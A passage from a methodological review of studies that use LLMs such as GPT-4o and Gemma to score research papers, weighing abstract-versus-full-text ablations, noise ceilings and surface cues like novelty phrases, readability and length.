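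The result may only reflect the samples, because the two columns describe different sets of papers, and the full texts cover only the 104 papers with source files. With 104 papers, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.4, so a real rise or fall could go undetected. A fair comparison would use the abstracts of the same 104 papers. Thelwall and Yaghi also warn that SciPost's reviewers tend to give a paper similar scores on all four criteria, so a correlation with "originality" may only reflect what the reviewers thought of the paper overall.

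On F1000Research, the full text took the correlation from 0.00 to 0.09, but the model gave nearly every paper the same score.

The most recent ablation does not use scores at all. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, propose that conferences use a model to find the papers closest to the line between acceptance and rejection, and send those to an extra human reviewer. The model sees two papers at a time and picks the better one. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then turns the wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each paper a strength θ, so that the probability of paper i beating paper j is

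P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

and it looks for the strengths that best fit all the results. Two papers with equal strengths each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger paper 73%. Choosing between papers avoids the problem of a model that calls everything a 3 or a 4.

For their main experiment, Epstein and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. They also tested full papers against abstracts as input, using 100 papers and five comparisons for each paper. They took a band of papers around the acceptance line in the model's ranking and measured what fraction of them fell in the same band of the human ranking. When the band contained 20% of the papers, the overlap was about 0.40 with full papers and 0.30 with abstracts. When it contained 50%, the overlap was about 0.70 and 0.66.

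Epstein and colleagues conclude that the full text "measurably improves fidelity", at a higher price. The improvement is only about two papers at band widths of 20% and 50%. In the 20% band, which holds 20 papers, the model placed about eight correctly from full texts and six from abstracts, while random choice would have placed four. In the 50% band, which holds 50, it placed about 35 correctly from full texts and 33 from abstracts. The full text stayed ahead at every width they tried, but this adds little evidence, since the wider bands contain the narrower ones.

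Five comparisons per paper also give only a rough ranking. In the main experiment, the model ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a rejected one 65% of the time after five rounds of comparisons and 71% after 40. Repeating the input test with all 1,000 papers and 40 rounds would settle the question for this conference. The full ranking cost Epstein and colleagues only about $120.

### Longer texts get higher scores

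The models nearly always gave higher scores when they had more text, regardless of how the correlations changed. All three models that Thelwall tested gave his articles higher average scores from full texts than from abstracts, by between 0.17 and 0.29 of a star, and GPT-3.5 gave its lowest average to titles alone. The average score for impact case studies rose when the summary was added and again when the details were added. In Langfeldt and colleagues' study, each of the three models gave its lowest average to titles and abstracts. The lowest average that a ChatGPT model gave any article in that study was 2.13 from an abstract and 2.89 from a longer text, so the extra text seems mostly to have raised the scores of articles that would otherwise have scored low.

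*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* reports the largest test. Two downloadable models scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, using clean text from the publisher's structured files. Each model scored each article five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text. With the full text, the average score rose from 2.456 to 2.605 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.690 to 2.944 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The average rose for all 15 journals with both models. Gemma's overall rise was about two-thirds of the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring journals when it scored articles without the full text.

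The exceptions are in physics, where originality scores for SciPost papers averaged 5.07 out of 6 from abstracts and 5.06 from full texts, and validity scores also hardly changed. Significance rose from 4.85 with abstracts to 5.05 with full texts, and clarity from 4.09 to 4.24, again with different sets of papers.

Researchers have offered two related explanations for the rise. Thelwall suggests that the extra detail gives a model enough evidence for a higher grade, and some of the reports he collected mentioned a lack of evidence as the reason for not going higher. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that a model working from an abstract penalises the article for omitting details that are in the full text. Either way, a rise in the average shows that the body affects the score, though a grader that simply rewarded length would produce the same rise.

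Some topics gain more than others when the grader has the full text, which can change rankings. The title or abstract mentioned patients in 32% of the articles whose Gemma scores rose less than most with the full text, compared with 22% of those whose scores rose more. Gemma gave relatively high scores to randomised trials when it had only the abstract and to soil research when it had the full text. GPT-OSS-120B favoured machine learning papers when it had only the abstract and food quality papers when it had the full text. These articles had no expert scores, so it is impossible to know which input was fairer to each topic.

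Some differences even out in larger groups. GPT-OSS-120B's average scores for the 15 journals correlated at 0.99 between the two inputs, so the choice of input would hardly affect a comparison of whole journals, though it might affect a comparison of individual papers. Mixing the two would be especially unfair. For instance, if a researcher used full texts for papers that are free to read and abstracts for the rest, Gemma's scores would give the free papers an advantage of a quarter of a star.

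### The results side by side

The table shows each study's correlation with human scores, except for Epstein and colleagues, whose figures are overlaps between borderline groups. The last column shows the change in mean score from the summary to the full text.

| Study | Documents | Model | Title and summary | Full text | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | ICLR 2017 papers | GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.091 | – |
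| Thelwall | 51 information science articles | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.674 | 0.625 | +0.28 |
| Thelwall | The same | GPT-4o-mini | 0.571 | 0.506 | +0.29 |
| Thelwall | The same | GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.675 | +0.17 |
| Kousha and Thelwall | 6,220 impact case studies | GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 | 0.175 | +0.14 |
| Langfeldt and colleagues | 58 information science articles | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No consistent winner | No consistent winner | Up for all three |
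| Thelwall and Yaghi | 250 ICLR 2017 papers | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.46 | – |
| Thelwall and Yaghi | 250 F1000Research papers | GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.09 | – |
| Thelwall and Yaghi | SciPost Physics papers (250 abstracts, 104 full texts) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 to 0.25 | Mixed | −0.01 to +0.20 |
| Epstein and colleagues | 100 ICLR 2025 papers | GPT-5-mini (main experiment) | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.70 | – |
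| *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* | 73,489 health and life science articles | GPT-OSS-120B | – | – | +0.15 |
| *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* | The same | Gemma 3 27B | – | – | +0.25 |

The type of document seems to matter. For journal articles in information science, the summary and the full text work about equally well. For impact case studies, the summary works clearly better, under instructions that led the grader to give nearly every complete document a top score. For machine learning papers, the full text works slightly better in the two more recent ICLR studies. One reason could be that ICLR reviewers were judging unvetted submissions, and a weak experiment may be visible only in the body. But F1000Research and SciPost reviewers also judge papers before formal acceptance, and the full text brought no clear gain there.

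The evidence on separate criteria is thin, coming only from the SciPost papers and Wu and colleagues' work on novelty. The full text did not help with originality in either, which is consistent with abstracts being written to state what is new. It seemed to help only with clarity. The full text ought to matter most for rigour, but the only direct evidence on that is SciPost's drop in validity, though the full texts there were typesetting code and covered fewer papers than the abstracts did.

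The results don't clearly show that newer models make better use of full documents. In tests on ICLR papers, GPT-3.5 did much worse with full papers than with abstracts, GPT-4o-mini did somewhat better with full papers, and Epstein and colleagues found a small advantage for full papers from 2025. But on Thelwall's articles, which were the same for each model, abstracts led by 0.05 for GPT-3.5, almost nothing for GPT-4o and 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than GPT-3.5. These differences are all within the range of chance. The models in the table also date from 2025 or earlier. A fair test of the current generation would need a few hundred papers with private expert scores, complete files and a model that uses the whole scale.

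## What equal accuracy from the summary does and does not prove

Thelwall and his co-authors usually treat these ablations as proof of guessing. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) says that similar correlations from abstracts and full texts show that the scores are "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* is more cautious and says it is not known why the scores align with human ones.

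### The argument for guessing

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Judging research properly, and especially its rigour, requires the methods and results.
2. A grader with only the title and abstract can't check those, so its score is a guess.
3. The grader agrees with experts just as well from the abstract as from the full text.
4. Therefore the grader is also guessing when it has the full text.

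Langfeldt and colleagues provide direct support for step 2. They found that ChatGPT, given only an abstract, sometimes listed details as missing when the article included them. In one report, it requested more information on the sample size, participants and data coding, all of which the full text described. A grader that lowers an article's score for such gaps is judging the abstract rather than the article.

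Step 4 doesn't follow from the other steps. Two students can both score 70% on an exam while answering different questions correctly, and a grader can likewise reach the same accuracy in different ways.

In another study, two AI models were almost equally accurate but relied on different things. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read a short pitch for a management study and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. GPT-4.1 was right 55.0% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano 57.5%. After the researchers cut much of the theory and the language about the study's contribution from the pitches, GPT-4.1 was still right 49.2% of the time, but GPT-4.1-nano fell to 33.3%, not far above the 25% expected from chance.

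At least three other explanations could produce a tie between summary and full text, or even a lead for the summary.

### The summary may repeat the body

If abstracts are honest and informative, a tie may just reflect how authors write them.

Different parts of a paper tend to get similar scores. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares scores from the abstracts of 497 human-written papers with scores from equally long stretches of their full texts. Rank correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across six traits. The traits, such as generality, did not include quality, so the scores show only that abstracts and bodies overlap. The overlap was smallest for links between disciplines, perhaps because the evidence for such links often lies outside the abstract.

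*Unveiling the Sentinels* (2023), a study of cybersecurity papers, suggests that the body of a paper can contain useful information that the abstract lacks. A conventional classifier trained to predict peer-review outcomes was right 83% of the time from abstracts, and did better with whole papers. The ChatGPT of 2023 did not use this extra information. It was right on 55.5% of the abstracts for which it gave a usable answer, but on only 50.6% of the full texts. The extra information may have been about topic or style, though, since a classifier can predict well without following an argument.

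### The body may add errors as well as information

A grader could use the body and still be no more accurate overall, because its misreadings offset what it learns. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models can struggle to find relevant information in long documents and may draw false conclusions from passages such as a literature review's criticisms of other people's work.

A simple model shows how large the errors would have to be. Let a be the quality visible in the abstract and b the quality visible only in the body. Suppose a and b are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and experts' scores equal a + b.

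- A grader that reads the abstract perfectly scores a. Its correlation with the experts is 1/√2, or 0.71.
- A grader with the full text scores a + b + e, where e is its misreadings, with a variance of 2. Its correlation with the experts is 2/√(2 × 4), which is also 0.71.

An ablation would show a dead heat, even though the grader with the full text detected every bit of quality in the body. (The misreadings would have to recur from run to run, or averaging would remove most of them.)

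If this explanation is right, the two sets of scores should not correlate strongly with each other. In the example, the correlation is only 0.50. In Thelwall's study of his own 51 articles, GPT-4o's scores from abstracts and from nearly full texts correlated at 0.858, so errors as large as those in the example can't explain why the two sets were equally accurate. GPT-4o-mini's two sets correlated at 0.608, so errors of that size are more plausible there.

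Langfeldt and colleagues' comparison of the written reports also fits the idea that the full text brings both gains and errors. When ChatGPT had the full text, its reports no longer included false complaints about missing details, but its scores correlated about as well with the department's expert ratings as they did without it.

### The scale may run out

The full document can also improve a grader's judgment in ways its scores can't show. This may be why, in Kousha and Thelwall's study of impact case studies, the correlation fell from 0.337 to 0.175 when the grader got the complete documents, 99% of which received the maximum score.

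Suppose that the model's underlying opinions of the complete documents follow a bell curve, and that everything above the lowest 1% gets a 4. Cutting the scale like this leaves only a fraction of the original correlation:

fraction left = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of documents below the cut, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. When p is 0.01, the fraction is 0.0267/0.0995, or 0.27. An observed correlation of 0.175 would correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.65, nearly twice the figure for summaries.

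The real figure is probably much lower, because the calculation depends on about 60 documents and on a bell curve that nobody has observed. But the calculation shows that a fall from 0.337 to 0.175 could occur even if the model judged the complete documents better. Kousha and Thelwall also found that correlations from summaries tended to be weaker in fields where the model's average score was higher. They suggest that high scores may be the problem, although the link across the 34 fields was weak (−0.27) and could be due to chance.

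The ceiling matters less for journal articles. GPT-4o's average score for Thelwall's articles was 3.16 from the longer texts, which left plenty of room for higher scores, so its equal accuracy from the summaries needs another explanation.

### Do full-text scores add anything? A worked example

An ablation usually ends by comparing how well the full-text scores and the abstract scores each correlate with the experts' scores. It is more useful to test whether the full-text scores contain information about the experts' scores that the abstract scores lack. This can be done with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree when a third is held fixed. Here, it shows roughly whether, among articles with the same abstract score, those with higher full-text scores also have higher experts' scores.

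Thelwall did not calculate it, but his table contains the three correlations that it needs. For GPT-4o, they are:

- abstract scores with human scores: 0.678
- full-text scores with human scores: 0.675
- abstract scores with full-text scores: 0.858

The top of the formula takes the agreement between full-text and human scores and subtracts the part that the abstract scores can account for:

0.675 − 0.678 × 0.858 = 0.093

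The bottom rescales the result according to how much variation the abstract scores leave unexplained in the other two sets:

√((1 − 0.678²)(1 − 0.858²)) = √(0.540 × 0.264) = 0.378

The partial correlation is 0.093/0.378, or about 0.25. If the abstract scores had captured everything useful in the full-text scores, it would be around 0.

With 51 articles, the rough 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.49, so the body may have contributed nothing or quite a lot. The estimate is about 0.24 for both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. All three models scored the same articles and were compared with Thelwall's own scores, so these results are not independent confirmations.

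The same calculation in reverse gives 0.26, so GPT-4o's abstract scores also contained some information that its full-text scores lacked. By the standard formula, the average of the two sets would correlate with Thelwall's scores at about 0.70, slightly better than either set alone.

Even a clearly positive partial correlation would not prove that the body helped. Scoring the same text twice would also produce a small positive partial correlation, because each set of scores contains random errors that the other helps to average out.

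### The noise ceiling

To allow for random errors, researchers need to measure how consistently a grader scores the same text. They can score every full text in two separate batches of runs and correlate the batches. This correlation is called the noise ceiling, because abstract scores can't be expected to correlate with full-text scores much better than the two full-text batches correlate with each other.

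A researcher with 30 runs can estimate the ceiling for all 30 without running a second batch. The researcher splits the runs into two sets of 15, finds the correlation h between the sets' averages, and calculates the ceiling as 2h/(1 + h).

The psychologist Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, devised a correction that uses these figures:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

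Here, r_xy is the correlation between abstract and full-text scores, r_xx is the correlation between two batches of abstract scores, and r_yy is the correlation between two batches of full-text scores. A corrected value of 1 would mean that, apart from random variation, the grader ranks the documents in the same order with or without their bodies. That would be much stronger evidence of guessing than equal accuracy, though it could also happen if the abstracts repeated everything important. A value well below 1 means that including the body changes the order, whether or not the changes are justified.

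Thelwall doesn't report the ceiling, but the gain from averaging his repeated runs implies that it is about 0.93. The corrected correlation for GPT-4o is then 0.858/0.93, or 0.92. With that much noise, two batches of scores from identical text would have produced a partial correlation of about 0.18. That is close to the observed 0.25, which is one more reason the 51 articles are not enough to settle whether the body contributed.

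Langfeldt and colleagues' appendix lists GPT-4o's average score for each of 58 articles and how much the 30 runs varied. That variation implies that repeating the runs would give averages that correlate with the originals at no more than about 0.95 for full texts and 0.93 for abstracts. The full-text and abstract averages correlated with each other at only about 0.8, or 0.85 after correcting for the variation between runs. Adding the body therefore changed GPT-4o's order of the articles more than rerunning the model would have. It is less clear whether the change was an improvement, because the answer depends on the measure. With abstract scores held constant, the correlation between full-text scores and the department's ratings is roughly 0.15 using ranks and 0.3 using Pearson's correlation.

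A grader can also look more responsive to the body than it is if its scores correlate weakly even between two batches of the same input. Langfeldt and colleagues found that Gemini's scores from different inputs mostly correlated weakly with each other. But Gemini gave nearly every article a 3, so its scores might have correlated just as weakly if the input had stayed the same.

The same reasoning applies to written reports. Langfeldt and colleagues measured how similar GPT-4o's reports were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Repeated reports on the same abstract scored 0.91 to 0.97. Reports on an abstract scored almost as high when compared with reports on the full text of the same article, at 0.89 to 0.97. But this measure partly reflects topic and format, which any two reports on an article share, and it evidently did not detect that the false complaints had disappeared.

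### The same problem in language research

Language-processing researchers met this problem years before anyone used ChatGPT to grade papers, in a standard task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Because the answer depends on how the two sentences relate, it shouldn't be possible to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

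*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) showed that a simple classifier could often tell whether a hypothesis followed from a premise, contradicted it, or did neither, without seeing the premise. It was right about 67% of the time on a widely used dataset, where chance is about a third. The people paid to write the hypotheses had left clues, such as using "nobody" or "no" when they needed a contradiction. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) found similar clues in a range of other datasets. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton) found that models often did surprisingly well on reading tests with only the question or only the passage.

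This kind of test is called a partial-input baseline. Giving an LLM grader only the abstract is a similar test. The 2018 results showed that the datasets contained shortcuts, and later work examined whether models given the full input used them.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains why a baseline trained on part of the input can't show whether a model trained on the full input uses all of it. A model trained on hypotheses alone is a different model from one trained on premises and hypotheses together, and its success shows only that hypotheses contain clues to the answer. Testing the model trained on both with the premise removed may not settle the question either. If its answer stays the same, perhaps it never used the premise, but it wasn't trained on incomplete inputs, so its behaviour on them may reveal little about what it normally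 does.

Most ablations of LLM graders use this remedy and share its weakness. A grader asked to "score this article" but given only 200 words has an unusual task. ChatGPT criticized some abstracts for missing details, which suggests that it treated them as complete but poorly documented articles.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes a more direct test. The researchers took examples that a model could answer correctly from partial input, then edited the rest so that the correct answer changed. A model relying on the shortcut would have kept its old answer. The models given the full input successfully used the edited context, even against a strong clue in the unchanged part, so they had learned to use the rest of the input although shortcuts were available. The equivalent for a grader is a sensitivity test, which edits the body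 so that the correct grade changes but leaves the title and summary as they were.

The opposite inference fails too. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a partial-input baseline can do poorly on a dataset that still contains trivial patterns, because some patterns are visible only when both parts of the input are present. In one example, the hypothesis is that a boy is crying, and in similar training examples, premises that mention a camera go with the label "contradiction". A model could learn that pairing without working out what either sentence means, and a test on hypotheses alone would not reveal it.

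In some ablations, such as those with machine learning papers, graders did better with the full text than with the summary. That does not show that they weighed the evidence, because the body may contain better surface cues, such as a long list of experiments.

### How well would human experts do with only the summary?

The ablation studies also lack a control group of experts who see only the summary. If careful human readers could predict the result of a full review from an abstract, it would be unremarkable that an LLM can too.

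Gong and colleagues' study comes fairly close. They asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to sort pitches into the four journal tiers. The experts were right 36.2% of the time, a little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches that had a clear winner. A group of 174 junior researchers did about as well by majority vote, at 40.8%.

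The experts did worse than the best specially trained model, which reached 59.2%. Short texts can therefore contain more clues to how a field will rank a study than experts use. But the pitches left out methods and results, which most abstracts include, so experts might do considerably better with abstracts. A journal's tier is also not the same as a score from a full review.

Studies of grant applications compare short and long versions more directly, with mixed results. In the Big Pitch experiment, the US National Science Foundation had one panel rate 15-page proposals and another rate two-page synopses of the same projects. Yarkoni (2012) notes in *Big Pitch or Big Lottery?* that the two sets of ratings correlated very little. One explanation he considers is that nobody can reliably tell a very good proposal from a fairly good one from a two-page synopsis.

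The experiment can't show whether length caused the low correlation. As *Does NSF know how to design an experiment?* describes, the synopses also left out the applicants' names and institutions, and a different panel rated them. Having a second panel rate the full proposals would have shown how closely two panels agree on the same material (the noise ceiling). Without that comparison, the low correlation could largely reflect ordinary disagreement between panels.

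An Australian trial that shortened proposals less found more agreement. Its seven-person panels read a nine-page research plan and a two-page track record for each investigator, according to *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'*. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports about 75% agreement with the standard procedure. If a funder accepts one proposal in five, two panels choosing at random would make the same decision 68% of the time, so 75% would be only a little above chance.

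Human experts also guess when a document leaves out the results. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares expert reviews of research ideas with reviews of the same ideas after other researchers had carried them out. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects relied heavily on the results, looked harder at the design of the experiments and found weaknesses that the earlier reviews had missed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), AI ideas scored 6.00 on expected effectiveness and human ideas 4.83, but after the ideas had been tried, AI ideas scored 4.13 and human ideas 4.78. The final difference was not significant when each idea counted as one data point. An abstract normally reports results, so it should mislead experts less than an idea alone.

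The experts who gave the reference scores may also have relied on abstracts, as Thelwall and Yaghi suspect some REF assessors did. In that case, a grader that read more carefully than the experts could appear less accurate. If it found a real flaw in the full text that they had missed and lowered the paper's score, its scores would correlate less with theirs.

A proper control would need three groups of independent experts. One would score a set of articles from the abstracts alone, and the other two would separately score the full texts. The correlation between the two full-text groups' scores is the human noise ceiling. If the abstract group's scores correlated with a full-text group's almost as strongly, equal accuracy from abstracts and full texts would be normal even for people who read everything they are given. If the correlation were much weaker, but an LLM was equally accurate from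 both, there would be much stronger reason to suspect that the LLM makes little use of the body.

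## Looking for surface cues in large sets of existing scores

Removing the body of a document can show whether a grader needs it, but not which features of the summary affect the score. The easiest way to look for surface cues is to reuse scores a grader has already given. A researcher measures a feature of the summaries, such as sentence length, and checks whether the grader's scores rise with it more than experts' scores do.

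Several of these screens reuse the same scores. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) used three ChatGPT models to score 107,212 articles by UK researchers. Once such scores exist, testing another feature takes little more than a short program, but any peculiarity in the scores will affect every study that uses them.

### How to run the screen

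1. Choose a feature and decide how to measure it before looking at the scores.
2. Measure it in every summary.
3. Within each field, check how the grader's scores vary with the feature.
4. Do the same for the expert scores, or for a proxy.
5. Test whether the feature has a stronger link with the grader's scores than with the experts'.

For the last step, *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* compares percentile ranks within each field instead of raw scores. The difference between a paper's two ranks is its rank gain:

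rank gain = grader's percentile − expert or proxy percentile

If ChatGPT ranks a paper at the 70th percentile of its field and the experts rank it at the 55th, its rank gain is +15. Gains average about zero across a field, so if papers with the feature have a positive average gain, the average for the rest must be negative.

To compare the two groups, researchers order all the papers by rank gain and use the Mann–Whitney U test on their positions. The test shows whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, but not how large it is. To measure the size, they divide the gap between the groups' average positions by the total number of papers and add 0.5. The result is the probability that a random paper with the feature has a higher rank gain than a random paper without it, counting ties as half.

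### Abstracts that claim to be new

Kousha and Thelwall used this method to study claims of novelty in 99,245 REF articles. They first removed copyright notices and standard headings such as "Originality/value", since authors don't choose these. A program then found 30,303 common three-word phrases in the abstracts. The small model Gemma 3 12B picked out 810 that might signal a claim of novelty, which the two researchers rated separately. They kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "a novel approach" and "the first study".

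These phrases appeared in 17.5% of the abstracts. The average advantage for abstracts that contained one ranged from 0.080 of a star in health and life sciences to 0.106 in social sciences. GPT-5-mini had also scored originality, significance and rigour separately, and the differences were very uneven:

| Subject group | Originality | Significance | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | +0.116 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
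| Physical sciences, engineering and mathematics | +0.103 | +0.027 | −0.009 |
| Social sciences | +0.133 | Smaller rise | Smaller rise |
| Arts and humanities | +0.074 | +0.053 | +0.037 |

Originality had the largest difference in 30 of the 34 fields. The four exceptions were in the arts and humanities, where few abstracts contained any of the phrases.

In the sciences, the rigour scores hardly changed. They should have risen too if ChatGPT rewarded confident prose in general, or if papers with these phrases were better in every way, so both explanations are less likely. ChatGPT seems to connect the content of the abstract with the definition of originality, which is roughly how Nunkoo and Thelwall suspected it might guess. But it could be accepting the authors' claims or recognising from the rest of the abstract that the work is new. Either would raise only the originality scores, so this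 pattern can't distinguish between them.

Abstracts with "report the first" averaged 0.348 higher for originality than other abstracts with novelty phrases, while those with "the first time" averaged only 0.106 higher. If the word "first" alone raised the model's scores, the two differences should have been closer. The gap may come from the kinds of papers that use each phrase.

Abstracts with novelty phrases had higher rank gains in 33 of the 34 fields, and the difference was significant in 26. But the effect can be small. In Clinical Medicine, the 1,582 abstracts with a phrase had an average position of 5,160 out of 9,602, compared with 4,731 for the rest. This gap means that a random paper with a phrase has a 54.5% chance of a higher rank gain than a random paper without one, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is highly significant despite its size because there are so many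 papers.

### Abstracts that are hard to read

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* applied a similar screen to the style of 99,277 abstracts, using correlations instead of rank gains. Its main measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

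Increasing the average sentence length by five words raises the grade by about two. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so it scores necessary technical terms and padding the same way.

For six health and life science fields, the study could use scores that Thelwall had given to individual articles outside his expertise, 500 per field. The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlates with the Flesch–Kincaid grade.

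| Field | ChatGPT | Thelwall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 |
| Public Health | 0.218 | 0.037 |
| Allied Health Professions | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 |

The gap is statistically significant by Williams's test in every field except Biological Sciences. Random error could still explain part of it, because the ChatGPT figures average many scores and Thelwall's do not, and noisier scores correlate less with everything. But for noise to explain the whole gap in Clinical Medicine, a second round of scoring by Thelwall would have to correlate with his first at only about 0.14, which seems implausibly low.

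ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with the Flesch–Kincaid grade in 23 of the 34 fields and fell in one. The departmental averages rose with it in nine fields and fell in six, including several in the humanities. In engineering, the correlations were 0.215 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.073 for the departmental averages.

The results for abstract length were less consistent. Longer abstracts went with higher ChatGPT scores in 22 fields and lower scores in seven. The correlation was 0.218 in history but −0.311 in clinical medicine. Higher departmental averages went with shorter abstracts more often than with longer ones, with significant negative correlations in 12 fields and positive ones in three.

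In the journal version of this study, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) are more cautious and accept that averaging by department may explain some of the gap between ChatGPT and the experts. However, the gap in the table above does not depend on departmental averages.

A preference for complex wording would be a bias, but it can't explain much of ChatGPT's agreement with human scores. A cue helps a grader match experts only if the experts' scores also correlate with it. A single cue can add at most roughly the product of its correlations with the two sets of scores to the correlation between them. In Clinical Medicine that is 0.329 × 0.124, or 0.04, and in Agriculture, the highest of the six, it is 0.06. If ChatGPT's accuracy comes from surface cues, it must rely on stronger ones, such as topic, or on a combination of many weak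 ones.

### Year, field, country and length

Thelwall and Kurt (2025), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, examined several features at once in 117,650 articles from 26 fields. The articles came from 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023, and the same journals supplied equal numbers each year to keep the quality roughly constant. GPT-4o-mini scored each title and abstract once. Thelwall and Kurt then ran a regression for each field to estimate the link between the score and each feature, holding the other features constant.

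Newer articles had higher scores in all 26 fields, although ChatGPT usually did not have the year. On its own, the year explained an average of 3.6% of the variation in scores within a field, with a range of 0.6% to 9.4% across fields. ChatGPT may score old ideas against current knowledge, or research may have improved.

Papers with longer titles and abstracts also tended to score higher in all 26 fields, and the association was significant in 23. Abstract length alone explained 3.3% of the variation in scores on average and 11.7% at most.

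Average scores differed substantially between fields. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics averaged above the highest overall yearly average in every year. Veterinary science scored lowest. Articles with Canadian first authors scored relatively well in every field. Most other countries with large research outputs also did well, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage.

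Year, length and country together explained an average of 12% of the variation in scores within a field. Thelwall and Kurt conclude that these factors aren't of overriding importance, but this may understate their influence, because scores from a single run contain a lot of random noise that no feature can explain. If the noise was as large as it was for Thelwall's 51 articles, the same features would explain about 40% of the variation in scores averaged over many runs.

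The size of the link between abstract length and score depends on what else the analysis includes. When Thelwall and Kurt added each journal's average citation rate, the effect of length shrank substantially, although it was significant in 25 fields instead of 23. They conclude that the link exists mainly because more-cited journals tend to publish longer abstracts. In the five fields where length mattered most, journals with longer abstracts tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.45. Within a single journal, the average correlation between length and score was only 0.11 to 0.25.

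The results also depend on which articles are scored. Longer abstracts tended to get higher scores among Thelwall and Kurt's medical articles but lower scores in the REF's Clinical Medicine. Thelwall and Kurt's sample included short case reports and journals that translate their abstracts into English, whereas the REF contains work that UK departments selected as their best. A simple preference for longer abstracts would not produce opposite results in the two sets.

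### Why these links don't show cause

Even if ChatGPT could perfectly identify new research, its originality scores would be higher for abstracts with novelty phrases, because novel papers often contain them. But authors' claims are not always reliable. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly different parts of each paper stated its main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A grader that relies on abstracts would therefore sometimes accept overstated claims.

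A cue can also be associated with higher scores because it is common in topics that score well. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* screened every word in 73,489 titles and abstracts, correcting for the large number of tests. It split the articles at the median GPT-OSS-120B score. "Novel" appeared in 12.0% of the higher-scoring half and 6.1% of the lower half, but "virus", "gene" and "cells" were also more common in the higher half. "Novel" often occurred near words such as "cell" and "therapeutic", so the model might be favouring laboratory biology, where the word is common. Comparing articles within the same journal partly controls for topic, and "novel" was still associated with higher scores in five of the 15 journals.

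The strongest cue in that screen was the word "we", which appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring half and 39.1% of the lower half. The association is not unique to the model. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) found that "we" and "here we" also went with higher REF scores, which experts assign, in health and life sciences, and suggests that the reason is the house style of prestigious journals. *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality* (2022) used the REF's individual scores for 122,331 articles and found words and phrases associated with higher or lower scores in each of the 34 fields.

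Comparing two graders can reveal a bias even without expert scores. GPT-OSS-120B scored virus research relatively higher than Gemma 3 27B did, while Gemma scored machine learning relatively higher. At least one of them must differ from the experts on these topics, but the comparison can't show which.

Departmental averages cause a more serious problem, because they can produce a rank gain even when the grader makes no mistakes. In the earlier example, department A has true scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and department B has 3, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose the two better papers in each department contain a novelty phrase. The proxy gives all four papers in a department the same rank, but a perfect grader ranks the better two higher. The papers with the phrase therefore gain an average of 19 percentile points in rank, and the others lose 19. The positive gains in 33 fields could arise because the better papers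 within each department are more likely to contain novelty phrases.

The gender study found another warning sign. ChatGPT did not see the authors' names, but papers with male first authors had higher rank gains in 23 of 34 fields. The difference was significant in 13 fields, 11 of them in men's favour. Using citations also slightly favoured men in most fields, whereas in an earlier study with individual REF scores it slightly favoured women. The researchers suspect that the departmental proxy may have reversed the direction, although the two studies also measured the citation advantage differently.

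### What a follow-up experiment must hold fixed

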